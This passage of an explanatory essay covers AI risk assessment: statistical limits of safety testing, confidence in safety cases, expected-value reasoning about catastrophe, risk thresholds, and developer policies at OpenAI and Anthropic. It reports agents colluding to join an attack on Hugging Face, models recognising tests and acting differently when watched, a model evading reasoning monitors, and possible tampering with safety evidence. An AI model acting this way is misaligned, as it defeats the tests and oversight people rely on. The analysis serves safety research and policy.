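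Copies of one AI model have the same weaknesses, so a situation that causes one copy to fail may cause thousands to fail. Copies that communicate can also influence each other. In OpenAI's July test, about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face after exchanging messages. The test therefore reveals much less about how agents would behave in other circumstances than 1,200 independent trials would. Even if every agent had behaved well, the result would have been closer to one trial without a failure than to 1,200 of them.

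A test record also applies only to the version of the model that was tested. A new version may have abilities that make new kinds of failure possible. A developer could argue instead that its methods have always produced safe models. Littlewood and Strigini considered this argument for software companies and found it weak. For someone who starts with no information about a method, n successes in n attempts give a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next attempt succeeds. After ten safe models, the chance that the next is unsafe would still be one in 12. That estimate is probably too high if the new model differs little from the last, and too low if it is much more capable.

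Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. If it passes 10,000 tests, only the 1,000 it did not recognise are evidence about its behaviour in real use, so the bound is again 3 in 1,000. If it recognises every test, no number of tests of the same kind can provide a bound.

A few unrecognised tests can still rule out the most blatant kind of deception. If a model would misbehave whenever it believed a situation was real, and it recognised 99% of tests, its chance of passing all 1,000 tests in a set would be less than one in 20,000. Tests are much weaker evidence against a model that would misbehave only rarely, since those rare occasions would also have to arise in tests it did not recognise.

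Models appear to be recognising tests more often. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reviews OpenAI's system card for two new models. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, while both new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether they follow people's intentions. Mowshowitz argues that equal scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, partly because he expects test results to become more misleading over time. His concern is reasonable, but a model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour, so more recognition does not prove that the scores are wrong.

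To correct a bound for test recognition, an evaluator needs to know what share of the tests the model recognises and how much recognising them changes its behaviour. Both are hard to measure. An evaluator reading the model's written reasoning can count only the tests it mentions recognising, and Mowshowitz says that GPT-6 Astra also recognised tests without saying so. A cautious correction needs an upper limit on the share of tests recognised, but this count gives only a lower limit.

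### How confident can a safety case be?

Because tests alone are not enough, developers combine them with other arguments in a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that such a case applies to deployment in a given context. A case for a model that only answers questions may therefore fail once the model can also run programs.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) distinguish three main kinds of argument a developer can make: that its model is unable to cause the harm, that controls would prevent the harm, or that the model can be trusted not to cause it. They also separate a claim from the confidence in it. For example, a weather forecaster may predict sunshine and have a record of such predictions coming true 95% of the time. A developer can likewise have modest confidence in a strong claim,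 such as that its model poses no risk of cyberattack, or more confidence in a weaker claim, such as that the chance of serious damage is below 1%.

Barrett and colleagues examined how confidence in the parts of a safety case determines confidence in the whole, using part of a case about cyberattacks. The developer claims that it could take its model offline within seven days of a new type of AI-enabled attack. To do so, it must detect the attack within one day, update the safety case within the next five, and shut the model down within one more. The argument has seven parts, including the assumptions that link these claims to the evidence and to the conclusion, and all seven must hold.

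If the parts are independent, confidence in the whole is the product of the confidence in each. For 95% confidence overall, each of the seven parts needs about 99.3%, because 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. Barrett and colleagues used much lower confidences as an illustration, such as 60% that monitoring would detect every new attack within a day, and the product was about 20%.

A second method adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 100%. Seven doubts of 0.7% add up to about 5%, which again leaves about 95%. Barrett and colleagues list independence among the assumptions of both methods, but the second doesn't require it, because the chance that at least one part fails cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances. The second method therefore gives a safe lower limit on confidence, though the limit is often too low to be useful. In Barrett and colleagues' illustration, the doubts added up to more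 than 100%, so the lower limit was zero.

The individual confidences are also hard to obtain. Barrett and colleagues tried using language models instead of experts in a version of the Delphi method, in which participants estimate a probability, see each other's reasons and revise their answers. The models gave seven of eight objections to the cyberattack case a probability of between 62% and 73%, including the objection that serious attacks might go undisclosed. Repeated runs gave similar answers, which shows that the method is consistent but not that it is accurate. Barrett and colleagues expect more work on the case to remove or reduce most of the objections.

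They conclude that it is still unknown whether anyone can reach the very high confidence needed when the possible harms are catastrophic. Assigning numbers is still useful because it shows which doubts matter most. If one part of a case has a 40% chance of being wrong and the rest have 1% each, the developer should work on that part before running more tests to support the others.

### When another argument helps

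Adding a claim that must be true for the case to succeed lowers confidence in the case, even if it makes the case more thorough. But a separate argument for the same conclusion can raise confidence, because the conclusion may still hold if one argument fails.

The Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain had a separate safeguard of this kind, a simple hardware protection system alongside its software one. The software was originally supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 times it was needed, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this, according to Bishop and colleagues. A review of the whole plant showed that one failure in 1,000 would be acceptable, partly because the engineers could make a stronger claim for the hardware. The hardware did not make the software more reliable, but it reduced what the engineers had to show, and later tests supported the figure of one in 1,000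 with high confidence.

Similar safeguards provide much less protection. Butler and Finelli considered three versions of a program, written by separate teams, that vote on every output. If each version fails once in a million runs, the program runs every second, and the versions fail independently, the chance of two failing together within an hour is about one in 100 million. If their failures are not independent, the chance could be as high as one in 100. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that separate teams make mistakes on the same difficult inputs.

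AI safety cases can have the same problem. Suppose a developer has two arguments that its model is safe, one from behaviour tests and one from monitoring. Each has a 5% chance of being wrong, and 2 of those 5 percentage points come from a shared cause, such as the model behaving differently when it detects a test. Both arguments are wrong about 2.1% of the time, compared with 0.25% if they were independent, and almost all of this 2.1% comes from the shared cause. More behaviour tests, or a third argument with the same weakness, would barely reduce that risk.

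OpenAI's findings about GPT-6.2 Astra are a reason to worry about such a shared cause. Besides recognising more tests, the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. Arguments from good behaviour in tests and from monitoring may therefore weaken together as models become more capable. Limits on what a model can access are a more independent safeguard, since they can work even if the model recognises every test. However, developers have to check that these limits work, and OpenAI and Anthropic failed to do so before their cybersecurity tests reached real systems.

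## How should decisions treat a small claimed chance of catastrophe?

After a regulator adjusts a developer's claim for the chance that the developer's argument is wrong, it still has to decide whether the project should go ahead. The usual starting point is expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose an AI project would save 100,000 lives by speeding up medical research, but might cause a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people alive. Judged by expected deaths, the project is worth doing only if the chance of catastrophe is below one in 80,000. At one in a million, the expected number of deaths is 8,000, and at one in 1,000 it is eight million.

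If the developer claims a risk of one in a million, the decision therefore depends on how much the regulator trusts the claim. The table is based on an assumed one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if the developer's argument is flawed.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Overall risk | Expected deaths | Lives saved minus expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,000 | +92,000 |
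| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 88,000 | +12,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 807,000 | −707,000 |

The project stops being worthwhile once the chance of a flaw exceeds about 1.2%.

### What delay costs

Refusing or postponing a project can also lead to deaths. Chan and colleagues say that an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures and other benefits years or decades sooner, and people those cures would have saved may die during a delay.

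Suppose a system would save 100,000 lives in every year of use, but releasing it now carries a one-off 1 in 10,000 risk of killing everyone. If another year of safety work would reduce that risk to 1 in 50,000, waiting would avoid 640,000 expected deaths, while 100,000 people the system could have saved would die. If a second year would reduce the risk only to 1 in 100,000, it would avoid 80,000 expected deaths, while another 100,000 people would die. A regulator should therefore wait one year and then approve the system.

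The value of a delay depends on how much it reduces the risk. If nobody does safety work during a pause, people die because of the delay and the risk may not fall. A pause by one developer reduces the risk less if a careless rival releases a similar system first.

These calculations count only people alive today. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom also counted the enormous number of people who could live in the future. He concluded that, on a utilitarian view, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. With so much at stake, even a tiny probability of catastrophe can outweigh every ordinary consideration, and some philosophers take this as a reason to distrust expected value.

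### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Yudkowsky described the problem in 2007, and Bostrom turned it into a short dialogue, *Pascal's Mugging* (2009). An unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises him a vast reward the next day. Even if Pascal gives the promise a probability of only one in a quadrillion, an offer of 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life is worth 1,000 days on average, far more than the wallet. The mugger can always win by promising more, unless the probability Pascal assigns falls as fast as the promised reward grows.

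Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that people should treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Otherwise, he says, they can needlessly end up poor and close to death. His own cut-off is about one in two quadrillion. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon proposed a much higher cut-off of one in 10,000. He reasoned that this was roughly a healthy 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, and that such men do not worry about it.

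One difficulty with ignoring small probabilities is that small risks add up. If a developer releases 10,000 systems and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk from each release is far below Buffon's cut-off, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1%. Anyone who uses a cut-off therefore has to apply it to the whole programme and decide what counts as one programme.

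Hayden Wilkinson accepts the conclusion that Monton wants to avoid. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) argues that a tiny chance of a good enough outcome can be better than a certain but modest benefit. Wilkinson starts with the certain benefit and considers a series of gambles, each slightly less likely to succeed than the one before but with a vastly larger prize. If each step is an improvement, the final gamble must be better than the certain benefit. Anyone who denies this has to say that at some point a slight fall in probability outweighs any increase in the prize. Wilkinson adds that a person who rejects fanaticism may have to let today's choices depend on how well life went in the ancient Indus Valley, which nobody can now affect.

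Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024) that every position on how to weigh tiny chances of enormous payoffs has an unattractive consequence. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years and works 99.9% of the time, then for one that gives 100 years and is slightly less reliable, and so on. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket promises 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working. A person who makes every exchange will almost certainly die that night. A person who stops turns down an enormous gain to avoid a very slight extra risk. The only other option is to deny that the last ticket is better than the first if each is better than the one before.

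Published estimates of rapid takeoff are far too high for this dispute to apply. In surveys, the median AI researcher gave a 10% chance that AI vastly better than humans would follow within two years of human-level AI. Even if only 1% of such takeoffs ended in catastrophe, the risk once human-level AI arrived would be one in 1,000, which is ten times Buffon's cut-off and trillions of times Monton's. A developer could claim a risk below both cut-offs, but the chance that its argument is wrong would usually put the overall probability of catastrophe well above Monton's.

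The dispute matters more for people deciding how much to sacrifice for future generations. Suppose someone's work on AI safety would reduce the risk of extinction by one in a billion. That is worth eight lives on average if only people alive today count, and the person can compare it with other careers in the usual way. If trillions of future people count too, that tiny reduction may outweigh almost anything else the person could do. Monton and Wilkinson disagree about whether it should.

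### Numerical limits

Regulators in several industries set limits on risk in advance and rarely calculate expected value from scratch for each decision. In aviation, the limit is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators use two limits, considering a plant unacceptable if it gives a member of the public more than a one in 10,000 chance of death per year, and broadly acceptable if the chance is below one in a million.

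*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines whether similar limits would work for the most advanced AI. It distinguishes a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm, from a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers extra safety measures. A compute threshold, based on the computing power used in training, is the easiest to measure, but computing power is a very imperfect guide to danger.

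A limit on each person's risk is not enough for AI. If AI had a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing everyone, each person's risk would be at the edge of what British nuclear regulators call broadly acceptable. But the expected number of deaths would be 8,000 a year, and if the catastrophe happened, all eight billion people would die at once. Most risk thresholds in other industries have different likelihood limits for different levels of severity, so regulators can set a much lower limit for the worst outcomes.

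The main objection to numerical limits is that nobody can estimate the risks of AI reliably. A limit also gives developers a reason to produce artificially low estimates. In the example above, a developer facing a limit of one in 80,000 would meet it if it assumed a 1% chance of a flaw in its argument but not if it assumed 2%, and nobody could easily show which assumption was right.

Koessler and colleagues reply that regulators and companies can use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, which are easier to check. Suppose society will accept at most a one in 10,000 chance per year that a model helps someone carry out a biological attack. Suppose also that 20 groups a year would attempt one, and that a model with a certain ability would raise each group's chance of success by one in 10,000. The total added risk would be about one in 500 per year, or 20 times the limit, so the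 model would need safeguards that stop 95% of the added risk. Developers would then test for the ability and the safeguards instead of estimating the risk again for each model.

This is a reasonable compromise, though it still relies on uncertain estimates of how many groups would try and how much the model would help them. It lets people argue about these numbers before a profitable product depends on the answer. Koessler and colleagues recommend that, until risk estimates improve, the limits should inform decisions but not determine them. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limits, because doing so means weighing harms to some people against benefits to others.

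Published limits would also show what developers mean by ratings such as Anthropic's "low". Koessler and colleagues find that thresholds expressed only in words appear very uncommon in regulation.

### Precaution against catastrophe

When nobody can estimate a risk, a regulator may rely on precaution. In its strongest form, the precautionary principle forbids any activity that might cause serious harm until someone shows it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that this principle would forbid everything, including regulation, since restrictions can also cause serious harm. For example, banning a new medicine may kill people the medicine would have cured.

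In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2007), Sunstein defends a narrower version. He argues that regulators should give catastrophic risks particular attention and be willing to buy a margin of safety, much as people buy insurance, even when they lack good information about the probability. They should still consider the price. In extreme cases, where they cannot assign probabilities at all, they may have reason to choose the option with the least bad worst case, if it does not cost too much.

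Building advanced AI could lead to catastrophe, and so could not building it. An advanced system might escape human control, but it might also develop a vaccine in time to stop a pandemic that would otherwise kill a large share of humanity. If the worst case is equally bad either way, comparing worst cases cannot settle whether developers should go ahead.

Sunstein's principle can still help, because regulators can compare how easily each mistake could be corrected. A government that delays a system for six months can reverse the decision, although it cannot bring back anyone who died while waiting. If an AI has escaped human control, people may never get another chance to choose. This difference favours short delays that produce useful evidence, but it is a much weaker argument for a permanent ban. The difference matters more if takeoff is rapid.

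### Who has to make the case?

Another approach is to require developers to show that their systems are safe, instead of requiring outsiders to show that the systems are dangerous. Developers have most of the evidence, and this rule gives them a reason to produce it. If outsiders had to show the danger, a developer could benefit from not running a test that might reveal it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends a rule of this kind for the whole industry. Once AI can automate or dramatically accelerate research in fields such as weapons development or AI itself, a developer should make "a strong argument" that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own and that nobody will use them to cause one. The argument has to cover misuse by the company's own staff, including its chief executive. It also has to account for possible tampering by AI systems with the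 evidence of their own safety.

Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard alone. Until February 2026, it had pledged to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is a serious objection to placing the burden on one company. A careful developer that stops while careless ones continue will leave them to build the most advanced systems, and may lose its ability to do useful safety research.

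The reply is to place the same burden on every developer. Anthropic says the best way to implement its recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether the argument is good enough. That would remove most of the competitive disadvantage, but it requires governments to act and, eventually, to cooperate. Until they do, each company can cite its rivals as a reason to continue. Anthropic's policy modestly limits this reasoning by requiring both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the risk report when a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to proceed.

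### When a developer cannot rule out danger

A developer can also treat a threshold as crossed unless it can show otherwise. OpenAI did this in August 2026 with Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity covers models that can find unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems by themselves, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. Based on early tests, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*.

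OpenAI had not yet classified Astra as Critical, but it paused any work with the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. The requirements included isolated test environments, limits on network access and stronger protection for the files that contain the model. OpenAI also planned to have government agencies and independent groups test the model before release.

In September OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, its first model to reach that level. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, in expert-led tests, the model found unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and in the core of an operating system, then built working attacks. If OpenAI had waited for this result before adding some of the protections that a Critical model needed, it would have gone several weeks without them.

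Suppose extra security costs $50 million, and using a Critical model without it would cause an average of $5 billion in damage. The security is worth its cost whenever the probability that the model is Critical exceeds 1%, so waiting until that probability passes 50% would be a bad mistake.

Taken literally, however, the rule would apply to every model, because no set of tests can reduce the probability that a model is Critical to zero. A warning that applied to every model would be useless. Developers should therefore choose a probability below which they will consider the threshold ruled out, based on a comparison like the one above. OpenAI gave no such number with its "cannot rule out", so outsiders cannot tell whether it meant 5% or 60%.

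The rule also determines only when a developer adds safeguards, and the developer still has to show that they are good enough. AFP reported that OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September, days after classifying it as Critical. According to InfoQ, OpenAI's system card also described a substantial decline in how well people could monitor the model's written reasoning. In August, OpenAI had strengthened its monitoring for risky actions and signs of misalignment, among other safeguards, so it was depending more on monitoring while one kind of monitoring was becoming less reliable.

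### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research

Anthropic's policy also sets a threshold for AI that automates AI research. The company reaches it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically and automation is probably one of the reasons.

For the second of these, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. If efficiency and computing power together normally improve a company's models by the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing power each year, doubling that rate means the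 equivalent of about an 81-fold increase each year.

Anthropic has revised this definition several times. An earlier version referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one, which Anthropic acknowledged could mean doubling either overall progress or researchers' productivity. In April it chose overall progress, which is much more demanding. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. In this model, researchers must work four times as fast to double the rate of discoveries without more experiments. Cotra estimates that they must now work about ten times as fast to double overall progress, because computing power is a separate source of progress and discoveries are getting harder. Anthropic would therefore have reached a threshold based on productivity much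 sooner.

In July Anthropic decided that the threshold would not apply if AI only prevented a slowdown. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its old rate, but AI keeps it at the old rate. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but Anthropic would not count this, because progress might stay steady instead of accelerating. This exclusion makes sense for a threshold meant to detect the start of an intelligence explosion, but less sense for a test of human control. When AI does much of the research, people may lose the expertise and opportunities to find problems, even if overall progress is steady.

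In the autumn of 2026, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares, people publicly disputed whether the company had crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the statements in Anthropic's prospectus with those in its safety documents.

| Date | Source | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report | Progress has accelerated by less than a factor of 2 |
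| 2 November | Anthropic's amended prospectus | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR | Anthropic had plausibly crossed it by 15 July |
| 6 November | Cotra | Anthropic appears to have crossed it already |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model does not meet it, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | Anthropic has met it, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

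The last two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic expects its research to go. The disagreement about July is narrow. According to Zinner, METR calculated that the figures in the private version of the August report implied an acceleration of 1.97, but most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not yet crossed the threshold of 2. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in the measurement, so how a company should act when it is unsure matters more than whether it had crossed the threshold.

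Under the rule that OpenAI used for Astra, which required only a plausible crossing, Anthropic would have treated the threshold as crossed in the summer, perhaps four months before it did. Anthropic's policy instead applies once the company determines that it has met the threshold, though the words "observe or expect" allow it to act on a forecast. This matters because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened. In October, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened.

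Forecasts allow an earlier warning, but outsiders cannot check the ones behind Anthropic's decision because Anthropic has not published them. The filing also does not specify which future models Anthropic means or how much acceleration it expects from them. Outsiders have less reason to distrust the decision than they would a reassurance, because it commits Anthropic to more work, though the decision may also appeal to investors.

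The practical consequences are also unclear. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic commits to pursue the relevant goals in its safety plan at this threshold, whatever its competitors do. These goals include keeping records of all critical AI development and using AI to search those records for security threats. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic had planned to take serious steps of this kind by the time it reached the threshold. But in its November filing, the company said it was still evaluating the implications of having met it.

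Crossing the threshold probably does not oblige Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic has promised that if it has built, or is about to build, a model that crosses the threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay development until it can make a strong safety argument. OpenAI also reports rapid progress towards automated research, so Anthropic would struggle to find such evidence. It has made a similar promise for when all its relevant competitors can make strong safety arguments, but that too requires strong evidence about other companies.

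### Preparing without certainty

Chan and colleagues argue that governments should prepare for an intelligence explosion before knowing whether one will happen. Normal policymaking would be too slow once an explosion began, so governments would need to create most of their powers and plans in advance, then activate them as evidence emerged.

Their first priority is information, so they want governments to consider requiring developers to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms are improving, and how they divide their research spending. Governments could also place independent auditors inside companies, as American nuclear regulators place inspectors at power plants. As a more immediate step, thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the information missing from METR's public report.

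Chan and colleagues want governments to develop ways to slow or limit automated research. Regulators could make further development conditional on adequate monitoring, or limit how much capabilities may increase in a given period. They could work with data centres on ways to pause particular research jobs without shutting down the rest. They could also require developers to run certain tests on networks cut off from the outside world. Countries would need ways to verify that others were keeping to any agreement, since each would otherwise fear falling behind.

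The remaining proposals concern adaptation. They include better medical defences against biological attacks and emergency plans for mass unemployment, international conflict or a loss of control over AI. Governments would also need safeguards against officials using AI to escape legal limits on their power. Many of these measures would be useful even if AI progress stayed gradual.

The more a measure costs, the more likely an explosion has to be for the measure to be worthwhile. Suppose an explosion would cause $100 trillion in losses if nobody prepared. Reporting rules and emergency plans that cost $10 billion and avoid 1% of those losses are worthwhile if the probability of an explosion exceeds 1%. A year's pause across the industry that costs $1 trillion and avoids 10% of the losses is worthwhile only if the probability exceeds 10%. Someone who gives an explosion a 5% chance should therefore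 support the first measure and oppose the second, but may still want the government to have the power to order a pause if the evidence changes.

That power could be abused even if the emergency it was created for never came. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed rules to slow research at every company except one it favours, and they also count delayed progress as a harm. Legislators would therefore need to decide in advance what evidence would activate the power, who would judge that evidence, and when the restrictions would end.
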